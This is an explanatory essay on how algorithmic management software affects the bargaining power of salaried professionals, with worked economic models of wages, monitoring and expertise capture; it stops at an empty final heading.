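# Algorithmic Management in Salaried Professional Work and Its Effect on Bargaining Power

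## What algorithmic management is and where bargaining power comes from

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part of a manager's job, namely assigning work, monitoring how people do it and judging the result. Researchers first described it among ride-hailing drivers, who work as independent contractors. Employers have since brought similar tools into offices, hospitals and software teams, where most staff are employees and many have years of specialised training. A program may set a nurse's shifts, or count the support tickets an engineer closes and pass the total to her manager before the annual pay review.

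Unions, employers and researchers disagree about how these tools affect employees' bargaining power, the ability to get better pay or conditions than the employer would offer unprompted. Professionals have usually had a good deal of bargaining power, partly because their managers could not see very well what they were doing. Software that lets managers see more may reduce that power, but it may also give employees a record of good work to point to in pay talks and perhaps take to another employer.

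### Instructing, monitoring and evaluating

Algorithmic management tools are usually grouped by the managerial task they take over. In *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD lists fifteen uses in three groups, which it drew up for a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. Instruction tools allocate schedules and activities, assign clients or give directions for a task. Monitoring tools track whether work is finished, how long it took and how fast it went, and some track a worker's location, the tone of calls and emails, or signs of fatigue. Evaluation tools set targets, reward or penalise performance, and keep leaderboards.

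Software can do any of this fully or in part. Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues (2022) reviewed evidence in *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts* and found that, outside ride-hailing and delivery apps, programs tended to assist human managers, who kept the final decision. Baiocco and colleagues point out that when a system is opaque, it can be impossible for employees to know whether a program or a human boss made a given decision, and very hard to contest it.

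Algorithmic management does not require AI. A rule that alerts a team leader when a ticket has stayed open for three days is algorithmic management. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a literature review for the EU agency Eurofound, separates such fixed "if-then" systems from those that learn patterns from data and make probabilistic judgements. Fixed rules are easier to audit. With a learned system, even the people who run it may be unable to state the rule behind a particular score, which makes the score harder to contest.

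Digital monitoring, which people often confuse with algorithmic management, means collecting data on workers through devices or software, whether or not the data are then used to make a decision. A door badge that logs arrivals is digital monitoring. If a program reads the log, marks someone as persistently late and lowers her rating, that is algorithmic management as well. Researchers define algorithmic management differently. The OECD includes the collection of worker data alone. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, a report from the European Commission's research centre, reserve the term for software that directs people ("algorithmic direction") or evaluates them ("algorithmic evaluation"). In their survey of EU workers, monitoring was more common than algorithmic management.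 Employers digitally recorded the working hours of 37%, while software allocated the working time of 24%.

Monitoring is worth distinguishing from algorithmic management. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) complain that researchers have often treated monitoring as only a way to collect data for algorithms, when it has effects of its own. It can also affect bargaining power. Suppose a firm records how its best analyst builds a forecast, but no program ever scores or instructs her. The firm still owns a record from which a junior colleague or an AI system might learn to do the same work. This know-how capture can weaken her position even though no algorithm manages her.

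An engineer who chooses to ask a chatbot to draft some code is using AI, but nobody is managing her with it, so Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues measure workers' own use of AI separately. However, the chatbot also becomes a monitoring tool once the employer counts her requests, ranks her against colleagues by the total, or keeps the logs for training.

### From the factory floor to the ride-hailing app

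The term "algorithmic management" dates from 2015, when Lee, Kusbit and colleagues used it in *Working with Machines* for software that takes on managerial functions, together with the arrangements that make the software work in practice. They studied Uber and Lyft and matched features of the apps to three managerial tasks. The program that paired drivers with passengers made decisions, the map of high-fare areas supplied information, and passenger ratings and the number of requests each driver accepted were used for evaluation. With these features, a few human managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers.

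Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers, and read driver forums and company blog posts. Drivers had about fifteen seconds to accept a request, and the app did not explain why it had chosen them. They cooperated more when they could work out the reason. One driver went as far as 17 miles for a pickup because he could tell that no one else was closer. Another refused a distant request because he could see three other cars near the passenger and assumed the system had made a mistake. Some switched the app off to avoid areas they disliked. Nineteen of the 21 drove only part time, so the interviews are better evidence of how people cope with such a system than of how it affects their livelihoods.

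In a nine-month study of Uber drivers, *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) concluded that Uber's control over drivers depended on an information asymmetry, meaning that the company knew relevant things the drivers did not. In professional jobs, the asymmetry has more often favoured the employee.

The practice is much older than the name. Lee and colleagues mentioned warehouse workers, Starbucks baristas and UPS delivery drivers, whose work software directed or evaluated before there was a general term for it. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues trace data-driven control to car plants that adopted computer-integrated manufacturing in the mid-1980s, and performance-monitoring tools to call centres in the 1990s. Baiocco and colleagues identify two earlier forerunners that needed no computers. One is bureaucracy as the German sociologist Max Weber described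 it, with formal rules that officials apply impersonally. The other is the scientific management of the American engineer Frederick Taylor, who broke factory tasks into steps, timed and standardised them, and explicitly meant to move knowledge and control of production from workers to managers.

Taylor's method is the more relevant of the two here because it was meant to shift power as well as raise output. The research survey *Taylorism on steroids or enabling autonomy?* reports the sociologist Simon Schaupp's argument that companies have adopted algorithmic management as a cheap alternative to automation. Full automation requires heavy investment, and workers under close software control remain more flexible than robots. Schaupp's argument is about production work. In office work, algorithmic management and automation may go together, since the records that help to manage an analyst can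 also help to build the system that replaces some of her work.

In conventional employment, the software has to fit into an existing hierarchy, and a human manager usually stands between the employee and the score, which could soften the score's effect. But Riso and colleagues note that drivers can fake a GPS position or strategically reject orders, while an employee with a supervisor nearby has little room for such tricks, and her employer can more easily see and punish them.

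### Why professional work was hard to supervise

A salaried professional is an employee on a salary whose work needs specialised training and judgement, such as an engineer, analyst, lawyer or nurse. Nurses are one borderline case because many in American hospitals earn an hourly wage, but their work raises the same problems of supervision, and hospitals have some of the most developed scheduling and staffing software.

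According to Baiocco and colleagues, a computer can take over a management task only if someone can express the task in numbers more or less unambiguously. A car ride nearly meets that condition because it has a start, an end and a price, and the passenger rates it a minute later. Most professional work does not meet it. A lawyer may draft a merger agreement one week and advise on a dismissal the next, and a count of documents would treat the two as equal. The quality of the work also does not show at once. A badly drafted clause causes damage only when the parties fall out, perhaps years later, and a shortcut in software may cause no trouble until the number of users grows tenfold.

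The employee also tends to know more about the task than her supervisor. When an engineer says a change will take two weeks, her manager often has no independent way to check. The change may take two weeks, or it may take four days, with the rest of the time going to tidying up older code, helping a colleague or going home on time.

Managers have traditionally dealt with this by relying on professional training, reputation and the opinion of peers, or by using proxy measures, such as hours online for useful work or lines of code for progress. Konjen (2025) argues in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* that algorithmic evaluation leaves out mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions because they are hard to measure, so people who contribute in those ways risk being undervalued. The paper is conceptual and has no data of its own, but many people who have worked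 under numerical targets will recognize the problem.

It is less clear how long professional work will stay hard to measure. Konjen also observes that large language models let evaluation systems take in peer feedback and the quality of communication in ways earlier software could not. A program that can read a merger agreement can assess more than its page count. Its judgement may still be poor, but the effect on bargaining depends on whether the employer trusts that judgement enough to act on it.

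### Four sources of bargaining power

An employee's outside option is what she would get by leaving, either the salary at another firm, less the trouble of moving, or income from freelance work. She has more bargaining power if a rival would pay her nearly as much as her present employer does. Evaluation software can affect this option. Baiocco and colleagues found that platform workers cannot easily carry their ratings from one app to another, and that having to rebuild a reputation locks them in. A salaried employee whose achievements are recorded only in her employer's dashboard faces a milder version of the same problem. A record she could show to other employers would make it easier for her to leave.

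The employer also has a fallback, which is what it would still get from the job if the employee left and a replacement or a machine took over. If only one employee understands the billing system, the employer's fallback is poor and that employee is in a strong position. Good documentation improves the fallback, as does an AI system that has learned from the employee's work. Baiocco and colleagues add that algorithmic control makes outside contractors cheaper to manage, so the employer can more realistically threaten to hand the job to another firm.

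An engineer who estimates that a task will take two weeks is drawing on private knowledge of the work. An employer who cannot fully observe effort or skill may end up paying extra for it, and economists call this extra pay an information rent. For example, employers may pay above the going rate so that staff have something to lose if they slack, and better monitoring weakens the reason to do so. Employees take some of the rent as slack in the day or freedom to do the work their own way, which is easy to miss in wage data. An employee who loses this part of the rent may earn the same pay but have a harder job.

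The last source is voice. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a disappointing organisation: leaving, which he called exit, and staying to try to change it, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight from someone who could leave, but if leaving is very easy, the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained, may go first. In Hirschman's account, loyalty holds people back from leaving, which gives voice time to work.

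Worker voice can be one employee's objection to a score or a union's negotiation over the whole system, but it must involve some influence on the decision, which employers do not always offer. The labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) that telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence, and that collective bargaining should cover whether to introduce a system and how to design it.

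### A formula for pay

Economists have a simple way to put most of these pieces together. It descends from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 solution to the problem of how two parties split a gain that neither can get alone:

w = o + β(y − o − f)

- **w** is the employee's pay.
- **o** is her outside option.
- **y** is the output, in money, that she produces in the job.
- **f** is the employer's fallback, after paying for the replacement or the machine.
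- **β** (beta) is the employee's share of the gain, between 0 and 1.

The part in brackets is the surplus, which is the output the two sides produce together, y, minus what they would get apart, o for her and f for the employer. Her pay is o plus her share of the surplus, and the employer keeps the rest of the output. The wage w maximizes (w − o)^β × (y − w − f)^(1 − β), where the first bracket is the employee's gain from a deal and the second is the employer's. Setting the derivative to zero gives β(y − w − f) = (1 − β)(w − o), which rearranges to the formula above.

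In this invented example, amounts are in thousands a year and β is 0.5, so the two sides split the surplus equally. An analyst produces 150 and could earn 90 elsewhere. If she left, the employer would get nothing from the job, so f is 0. The surplus is 60, and she gets half of it on top of the 90, so her pay is 120.

Now the firm installs software that records how she works, and a less experienced colleague can follow the record, so the employer's fallback rises to 40. Her output and her prospects elsewhere have not changed, but the surplus shrinks to 20 and her pay falls to 100. If the tool also makes her more productive, so that y rises to 170, her pay recovers to 110. If she can also take a verified record of her results with her when she applies for jobs, and this raises her outside option to 100, her pay rises to 115.

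| | Output y | Outside option o | Fallback f | Surplus | Pay w | Employer keeps y − w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 150 | 90 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 30 |
| Employer captures know-how | 150 | 90 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Tool also raises output | 170 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 110 | 60 |
| Record becomes portable | 170 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 115 | 55 |

In this example she ends up 5 worse off and the employer 25 better off, although the tool has made her work more valuable and helped her on the job market. Whether she gains or loses depends on which term changes most. If output had risen by 40 instead of 20, the increase would have offset the whole effect of the captured know-how, and the portable record would have left her better off than at the start.

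The change in pay also depends on β, which is easier to overlook. When the three quantities change, pay changes by β times the rise in output, minus β times the rise in the employer's fallback, plus (1 − β) times the rise in the outside option. For the whole sequence above, that equals 10 − 30β. An employee with a β of 0.8 loses 14, because she was taking most of a surplus that the tool has shrunk. One with a β of 0.2 gains 4, because she never had much of the surplus and the better outside offer matters more to her. Pay stays the same when β is one third. The same software could therefore, without anyone intending it, hurt the strongest bargainers in an office and help the weakest.

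A union might win workers a larger share of the surplus. With the figures in the last row, raising β from 0.5 to 0.7 would lift pay from 115 to 121. A union could also weaken the employer's fallback, because replacing a whole department at once is much harder than replacing one analyst with the help of her records. If a joint walkout would leave the employer with only 10 per job instead of 40, pay at the original β of 0.5 would be 130.

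When o and f together exceed y, there is no surplus left and the formula no longer describes a wage. In the first row of the example, this happens once the fallback passes 60. The employer then does better without her, and the job ends. A study that looks only at the pay of people who kept their jobs would miss these job losses.

The formula also assumes that both sides know all the numbers. Suppose the analyst produces 150 but her manager, going by impressions, thinks she produces 130. Bargaining on the manager's figure gives her 110 instead of 120, so accurate measurement would raise her pay by 10. A colleague with the same outside option who produces 130 but is thought to produce 150 would lose 10 if measured accurately. The formula also covers only pay. People bargain over the freedom to decide how to do their work or to refuse a bad instruction too, and an employee can lose a lot of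 that freedom while w stays the same.

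## The case that it moves power to employers

An employment contract fixes a salary, but not how much work the employer will get for it. For that reason the economist Richard Edwards called the workplace a "contested terrain" in 1979. Managers try to get more out of the time they have paid for, and employees try to keep some control over it. People who think algorithmic management weakens employees see the software as the latest tool in this contest, one that managers mostly control.

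Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) make this case in *Algorithms at Work*, a review of research from several disciplines. They object that management scholars and economists had mostly studied algorithms as aids to better decisions and coordination. They compare algorithms with two older ways of controlling work, the assembly line and bureaucracy. Software can track more of what people do than either, and it gives feedback immediately, whereas an appraisal might come months later. It is also harder for employees to understand, partly because companies usually keep its methods secret.

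### Six mechanisms of control

Edwards divided control into directing, evaluating and disciplining workers. Kellogg and colleagues found that employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding. Many of their examples come from ride-hailing and freelance platforms, but all six mechanisms also appear in skilled work.

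Software restricts workers when it shows them only some information or allows only some actions. One hospital used software to limit, in real time, the requests that pharmacy assistants could make to load stock into a storage robot. This helped customers waiting for prescription refills but made the assistants' work more intense. Software can also recommend actions, which is gentler. A retail technology company relied on its fashion buyers' expertise to choose future stock until it began mining the results of past choices to recommend more profitable ones. Judges and prosecutors resented software that predicted defendants' risk, because they could not understand how it reached its predictions.

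Employers use recorded data and ratings to evaluate workers. Klick Health, a Canadian healthcare consulting firm, used machine learning to calculate how long staff took on average to do various tasks, and alerted managers when a project seemed to be going off track. Another consulting firm rated employees on how likely they were to leave and marked some as a high "flight risk". Many newsrooms used data on readers' preferences to manage journalists' workflow.

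Replacing means firing people quickly or automatically and finding substitutes for them. Ride-hailing apps can do both. Professionals face a milder version in recruitment. On LinkedIn, a recruiter could enter a current team member as the model candidate and get a ranked list of similar people. A firm with such a list has a better fallback if that team member asks for a raise. Kellogg and colleagues give two examples of rewarding. A trading system gave extra stock listings to specialists, the traders responsible for particular shares, who followed its rules. American hospitals used game-like rewards to get surgical trainees to practise longer on a simulator.

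The surgical trainees probably benefited, since they could take the skill to their next hospital, while the pharmacy assistants just had to work harder. Kellogg and colleagues accept that results vary, and describe managers at a digital marketing agency who softened the effect of the scores and reduced stress by working closely with the staff concerned. Their cases are good evidence that employers use all six mechanisms, but they do not measure the effect on pay.

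Employees may also accept this kind of control because it does not feel like control. Lindsey Cameron, a Wharton business school professor who studies ride-hail drivers, told Knowledge at Wharton that each exchange with the app gives the driver a small but real choice, and that these choices keep drivers online, as the company wants. In the same interview, she said algorithmic management of white-collar work was "already here".

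### Why closer watching can lower pay

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, work out how large the information rent has to be. Suppose an employee can shirk (do less than the job requires) and her employer only sometimes notices. The threat of dismissal would not worry her if she could immediately get an equally good job, so the rent depends on the job market as well as on monitoring.

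The model has these quantities:

- **w** is pay.
- **b0** is income while out of work.
- **e** is the cost to her of making the effort, in money.
- **q** is the rate at which the employer catches someone who shirks.
- **a** is the rate at which people out of work find jobs.
- **b** is the rate of ordinary job loss, for reasons unrelated to effort.
- **r** is the interest rate.

Let E be the value of having a job and U the value of being out of work, each counting all the income and effort she expects in future. Shirking saves her e a year, and with probability q a year it costs her the job, a loss of E − U. She does the work as long as q(E − U) is at least e. An employer that pays no more than it has to will set pay where the two are equal, so

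E − U = e/q

Multiplying a value by the interest rate turns it into a yearly amount. The yearly value of a job is pay less effort, less the expected cost of ordinary job loss:

rE = w − e − b(E − U)

The yearly value of being out of work is the income people get then, plus the expected gain from finding a job:

rU = b0 + a(E − U)

Subtracting the last equation from the one before gives r(E − U) = w − e − b0 − (a + b)(E − U). Putting e/q in place of E − U and rearranging gives the wage:

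w = b0 + e + (e/q)(a + b + r)

The first two terms compensate her for the out-of-work income she gives up and for her effort. The last term is the information rent, which shrinks as q rises.

In an invented example, b0 is 40 and e is 10, both in thousands a year, while a is 1.8, b is 0.15 and r is 0.05. With a q of 0.5, an employer takes two years on average to catch someone who shirks. Then e/q is 20 and a + b + r is 2, so the rent is 40 and the wage is 90. If every employer installs software that raises q to 2, the average time to catch a shirker falls to six months, the rent to 10 and the wage to 60. Nobody shirks before or after the change, so the same people do the same work for a third less pay.

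At a wage of 60 a year, though, employers want more staff. More hiring makes jobs easier to find, which weakens the threat of dismissal, so employers have to pay a bit more. If the job-finding rate *a* doubles to 3.6, the average job search shortens from nearly seven months to a little over three, and the wage recovers to 69.

| | q | a | Information rent | Wage w | Share out of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
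| Before the software | 0.5 | 1.8 | 40 | 90 | 7.7% |
| Software, before hiring responds | 2 | 1.8 | 10 | 60 | 7.7% |
| Software, after hiring rises | 2 | 3.6 | 19 | 69 | 4.0% |

The last column follows from the model's assumption that, once things settle down, as many people find jobs as lose them, which makes the unemployment rate b/(a + b). Some workers gain because fewer of them are unemployed. But the wage cannot return to 90 unless the software also makes staff more productive, since employers hire more people only because labour has become cheaper.

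The fall to 60 also depends on every employer using the software. If one firm raised q to 2 while the rest paid 90, being out of work would still be worth 76 a year (40 plus 1.8 times 20), because good jobs would be easy enough to find. That firm would have to pay 76 + 10 + 0.2 × 5, or 87. Pay would therefore change little at a single office with intrusive software, and a study comparing that office with its neighbours could miss most of the effect of the whole profession adopting it.

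The model assumes that dismissal is the only punishment, which fits professional work poorly. Few firms fire a senior engineer over a slow quarter, but they might pass her over for promotion or cut her bonus. Software that detects slow quarters could make those threats more effective too.

### Power-biased technological change

Earnings inequality in the United States rose a great deal between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Economists have mostly explained technology's part in this by the increased demand for skilled workers that computers created. Skott and Guy (2007), in *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change*, suggested that computers also made some workers easier to monitor, and that those workers lost power whether or not their skills had changed. Before the 1980s, trucking companies usually had only a vague idea of where their drivers were. Once satellite tracking let companies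 locate them, driving a truck still took as much skill, but drivers had less chance to use the slack in their schedules, and companies could gradually remove it.

Skott and Guy modelled two groups of workers who differ only in how closely employers can watch them, and raised the quality of monitoring tenfold for one group. If the employer needs both groups in nearly fixed proportions, the watched group's wage falls from 4.45 to 2.55 in the model's units, its effort increases by about a third and its unemployment rate rises from 21% to 25%. The other group's wage rises to 8.11. If the employer can substitute one group for the other more easily, the watched group's wage rises instead, to 5.73, and its workers are better off overall even though they work harder. This can happen because employers' inability to see effort creates waste, and when monitoring reduces that waste, workers can receive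 part of the gain through higher wages and more jobs.

Skott and Guy think substitution is difficult in practice, because estimates of how easily employers swap one skill group for another are low. That favours the pessimistic result, though they also report an intermediate case in which the watched group's wage hardly changes while the unwatched group's rises by half. In all these versions, the unwatched group does at least as well as the watched one.

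Their low-power group stands for low-paid workers, and professionals would mostly have belonged to the other group. The model applies to a salaried analyst only if software has made her as easy to observe as the truck driver, while the people who read her dashboard are still hard to observe. That seems plausible for work that leaves a detailed digital trail, but less so for work done mainly in meetings or at a bedside.

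### Pay set by personal data

In these models everyone in a group earns the same wage. Dubal (2023), in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, examines what happens when firms can set pay person by person. She calls this algorithmic wage discrimination, which means paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using formulas that keep changing and detailed data on location, behaviour, demand and the like. The practice includes deciding who gets which task, since this also affects hourly earnings.

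Dubal, a law professor, based the argument on several years of fieldwork among on-demand workers, mainly in ride-hailing, who were organising. She compares the practice to price discrimination, where a seller charges each customer as much as that customer will pay. An employer could similarly pay each worker as little as that worker will accept. The employer can calculate what it takes to get the behaviour it wants, while workers can only guess how it set their pay.

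Salaried professionals mostly do not have hourly rates that change with demand. Dubal distinguishes two kinds of pay setting. One uses productivity analysis alone and is most evident in ordinary employment. The other also uses supply, demand and personal data to keep labour costs down, and is most common where firms treat workers as independent contractors. A salaried version of the second kind could work through raises. Suppose two analysts are equally good, but one would leave if paid less than 110 and the other would stay for 95. An employer that cannot tell them apart may pay both 110 to avoid losing either. With a reliable flight-risk score, it can pay the second analyst 95, and she may never learn that her colleague earns more. A firm might buy such a score to find people who deserve a retention bonus, but it could also use the score to identify people who would stay without one.

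Some evidence suggests that tools for this kind of pay-setting are on sale. *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* (2025), a brief from the American research organisation Equitable Growth, reports that researchers screened 500 companies that sell AI for managing staff and judged 20 of them highly likely to enable it. Four of the 20 made products for health care, and nine sold products across several industries, including finance and technology. Sixteen linked their products directly to payroll or personnel systems. Most gave workers no view of the data or logic behind their pay. The researchers assessed what the products can do, so the screening does not show that any nurse or analyst earned less.

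Employers may also personalise pay without using software sold for that purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* describes how monitoring data enter ordinary payroll and scheduling software as thresholds, automatic deductions and eligibility flags, any of which can quietly change what someone earns. Nursing is the clearest professional case so far. According to the AI Now Institute's *life under the algorithm*, researchers have found apps that allocate nurses' shifts, set their pay and monitor their performance. However, this arrangement is close to platform work, and most hospital staff are not employed that way.

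### Scores, rankings and organising

Employers can gain from keeping a system opaque. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company whose software recommended customers to its salespeople without giving reasons. The salespeople were paid partly on commission, and the recommendations often contradicted their own judgement, so they only pretended to follow them. The company eventually fired many of the salespeople. Kellogg and colleagues argue that employers deliberately withhold such information to limit workers' ability to contest how the gains are shared.

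An employer could say it keeps its appraisal formula secret to stop employees from gaming it, as online platforms often do with their rating formulas. In 2020, unionised employees at IBM in Japan complained that the company would not explain how it used AI to help evaluate staff and decide on raises. Fordham Law News reports that the dispute went to a labour relations commission and ended in a settlement, in which IBM agreed to tell the union which 40 categories of data it used. Knowing the categories helps, but an employee also needs to know how much each one counts to tell whether a low score is fair.

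An employer can also compare colleagues to learn how long work takes, which employees might not volunteer. A manager who doubts an engineer's two-week estimate can look up how long similar changes took everyone else. Klick Health's average task times could be used this way. Each employee who works faster to look good lowers the average and makes everyone else's estimates look padded. The staff could protect their slack only by agreeing to work more slowly, which is hard to arrange and easy for any one of them to break. Averages also penalise people whose work really is harder. Equitable Growth found that many vendors applied the same benchmarks to different roles without allowing for the complexity of tasks.

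The same records can discourage employees from acting together, a concern central to the law professor Rogers's (2023) account of workplace data in *Data and Democracy at Work*. Rogers argues that companies have driven down wages by suppressing workers' ability to organise, and that American labour law encourages employers' dominance. Employees who think their messages are being read may never contact a union, which leaves no dismissal or complaint to investigate.

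Surveys of union organisers suggest that employers increasingly use automated management and surveillance tools to discourage organising. The share of private-sector union elections in which they did so rose from 14% in 1999–2003 to 32% in 2016–2021, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). These figures come from the union side and don't measure how many campaigns failed because of the tools or never began. Rogers also writes mainly about lower-paid service workers, and contrasts people who use technology to do their work or run a business with people who receive orders, and even discipline, through apps and tablets. Professionals have mostly belonged to the first group, although they too write to one another on systems their employer owns.

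### Scarce skill and the employer's record of it

One objection is that much of this argument concerns effort that employers cannot see, which may not be what they pay professionals for. A good tax lawyer is expensive because few people can do her work. If she earns 200 and only 5 of that rewards unseen effort, perfect monitoring can take away only 5, so the truck driver's case would have little bearing on hers.

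But recording her work can make the skill itself less scarce. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) model a firm and several workers over two periods. In the first, the workers decide how much of their knowledge to use where the firm can record it, and the firm trains an AI system on the records. In the second, the firm can produce something even if a post stays empty, either with the AI alone or with a less skilled person using it. This raises the employer's fallback in the bargaining formula, which lowers later wages however hard or honestly the worker worked.

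When a worker shares her knowledge, her colleagues lose too. If two lawyers handle similar cases, either one's records may be enough to train the system, so neither can protect her position by refusing alone. Neither can charge much for her data either, because the firm can turn to the other. Cullen and colleagues find that giving each worker the right to sell her own data can therefore leave all of them worse off than if the AI did not exist. Workers who see this coming may hide what they know, which reduces output and can hurt the firm enough that it might do better to promise not to train on their work.

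*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the transfer can happen during ordinary work. In its example, a customer-support worker replaces an AI assistant's unsuitable answer with an exception for a customer in hardship. The system logs the correction, a quality team approves it as a model answer, and engineers use the two answers as training data for the next assistant. At each step it becomes harder to trace the contribution to her or to remove it. If she leaves, she keeps what she knows but loses the prompts, examples and saved corrections she built up, while the company goes on using them, and stopping the monitoring would not undo this.

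Customer support also provides the best evidence that software can spread skill. Ekelhart and colleagues describe a rollout to more than 5,000 support workers in which an assistant trained on the conversations of successful workers raised productivity by 15% on average, with the largest gains among novices and less skilled workers. An employer has less reason to pay extra for its best workers when beginners perform more like them, although the productivity gain does not prove that the best workers' pay fell. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, sort technologies into five kinds and conclude that only the kind that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers, because it creates demand for new expertise. Technology that levels expertise may help novices but hurt the experts whose knowledge it spreads.

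How far this applies to a tax lawyer depends on how much of her work is recorded. In a survey of American workers by Cullen and colleagues, more than 80% said they had at least some expertise in client interaction or project management that their firm's documents and training materials did not cover. Some of that expertise is judgement about a client's temper or a colleague's reliability, which may never be recorded. A client may also want a particular lawyer to answer for the advice, however good the system is. But a firm can improve its fallback even if it can copy only part of the lawyer's work, as in the earlier example of the analyst.

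Employees seem to take the threat seriously. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises a later version of the work by Cullen and colleagues, with 971 participants from an online survey platform. Half of them watched a video explaining that firms can train AI on records of people's work, including their survey answers. In that group, 41% turned down a $10 bonus for letting researchers use their past survey data, compared with 25% of those who watched a video without this information. Giving up $10 is better evidence than an opinion, but the choice concerned survey answers and shows what people fear. Cullen and colleagues' economic model predicts a later loss of pay, which they did not measure. Measuring it would require following similar professionals in a firm that records only some of them to train AI, and comparing their raises, outside offers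 and dismissals over several years.

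## The case that better measurement serves employees too

An employee whose manager underrates her could gain from better measurement, like the undervalued analyst in the bargaining example. Employers' organisations argue that algorithmic management can help many people in this way. Economists also use incentive theory to explain how a more accurate measure could benefit both sides.

### The employers' case

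BusinessEurope (2023), a federation of employers' organisations, argues that more objective appraisals could bring recognition and promotion to people who have often suffered from bias, such as disabled workers, ethnic minorities and non-native speakers. It adds that human managers can be opaque and biased too, and that software could help them recommend training suited to each person. At Klick Health, alerts told managers when a project was going off track. Such alerts might get an employee help before she missed a deadline, as long as her manager did not simply mark her down. *AI at work* (2026), a position paper from the German employers' federation BDA, describes AI and algorithmic management as "central to further developing job quality". Both organisations were arguing against new EU legislation, and most of these benefits are predictions.

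BusinessEurope cites OECD surveys in which 45% of workers who used AI in finance, and 43% in manufacturing, thought it had improved how fairly their manager treated them. Many of those workers used AI without being managed by it, and workers who knew that AI was helping to manage them were less positive about its effects. BusinessEurope suggests this comparison may be too negative, since it leaves out people who have not noticed the software because it has done them no harm. But it could equally leave out people whose ratings the software has lowered without their knowledge.

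Managers often think algorithmic management tools improve their decisions, according to the OECD's survey of firms in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025). But Aloisi and De Stefano cite a survey in which nearly half of EU employers distrusted AI for staffing decisions, although 42% already used it.

### The informativeness principle

Bengt Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when an employer should base pay on extra information about someone's work. In his model, the employer sees the result but not the effort behind it, and the result depends partly on luck. Paying for results gives the employee a reason to try, but it also exposes her to bad luck, and she will want compensation for that risk. Holmström proved that a second piece of information is worth using if, and only if, it reveals something about her effort that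 the result does not. Economists widely believe this informativeness principle to be the most robust result in the field, according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*.

In symbols, let x be the result, y the extra information and a the effort. The extra information is useless exactly when the probability of seeing x and y together splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

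Effort then appears only alongside x, so once the employer knows x, learning y does not improve its guess about a. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives the example of insurance against break-ins. If an owner's precautions make a break-in less likely but do not affect how much damage it causes, the insurer learns nothing more about the owner's care from the size of the loss.

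Holmström's 1979 example of useful information is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If both sides can find out which component failed, the repairman should earn more when the fault was in a part he did not control. An engineer whose release slipped because another team delivered late would want the software to record the late delivery. Holmström's principle also supports comparing colleagues when their results help separate effort from luck. The task times that make one engineer's estimate look padded might also show that everyone found this quarter's work slow. However, Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can harm cooperation or encourage them to collude.

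Any informative signal, however noisy, has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use. Holmström's proof shows that the employer can gain from it without making the employee worse off, and could then pass on part of the gain, though the proof does not require the employer to do so.

The model also assumes that both sides see the information. In a footnote, Holmström acknowledged that employment contracts rarely mention monitoring data and that employees often do not know what the data contain. He expected firms to honour the agreement anyway, to protect their reputation in the labour market. Reputation is a weak safeguard when an appraisal formula is secret, because employees may not find out that the firm has broken the agreement.

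### What a more accurate measure is worth

A simpler model, which Holmström developed with the economist Paul Milgrom, makes it possible to calculate the gain. The employer pays a fixed amount plus a share of measured output, with these quantities:

- **F** is the fixed part of pay.
- **s** is the employee's share of measured output.
- **e** is her effort, which is also her average output.
- **c** is the cost of effort. Making an effort of e costs her ce²/2.
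- **ρ** (rho) is her aversion to risk.
- **σ²** (sigma squared) is the noise, meaning the variance of the errors in measuring her output.

Her average pay is F + se. She increases her effort until a little more would cost her as much as it earned, which happens when e = s/c. Bearing the risk costs her ρs²σ²/2. The joint gain of the two sides is her output minus both costs:

e − ce²/2 − ρs²σ²/2

F drops out because it only passes from one side to the other. Putting s/c in place of e and choosing the s that makes the joint gain largest gives

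s = 1/(1 + ρcσ²)

The joint gain is then s/(2c).

Suppose ρ and c are both 1 and the noise is 3. The best share is then 0.25 and the joint gain is 0.125. If software cuts the noise to 1, the share rises to 0.5 and the joint gain doubles to 0.25. The employer can tie more of her pay to the score because it depends less on luck, and she works twice as hard. The cost of the risk she bears still rises, from 0.094 to 0.125, because each point of the score now changes her pay by twice as much.

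This calculation assumes that the errors average out to zero. Reducing noise does not correct a score that consistently undercounts someone's work, perhaps because the software misreads a non-native speaker's writing. If the score undercounts a worker's output by 0.1, she loses 0.025 when the share is 0.25 and 0.05 when the share is 0.5. An employer that trusts a biased score more because it is precise may therefore treat her less fairly. BusinessEurope concedes that a system that copies existing biases would make discrimination systematic.

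### Who receives the gain

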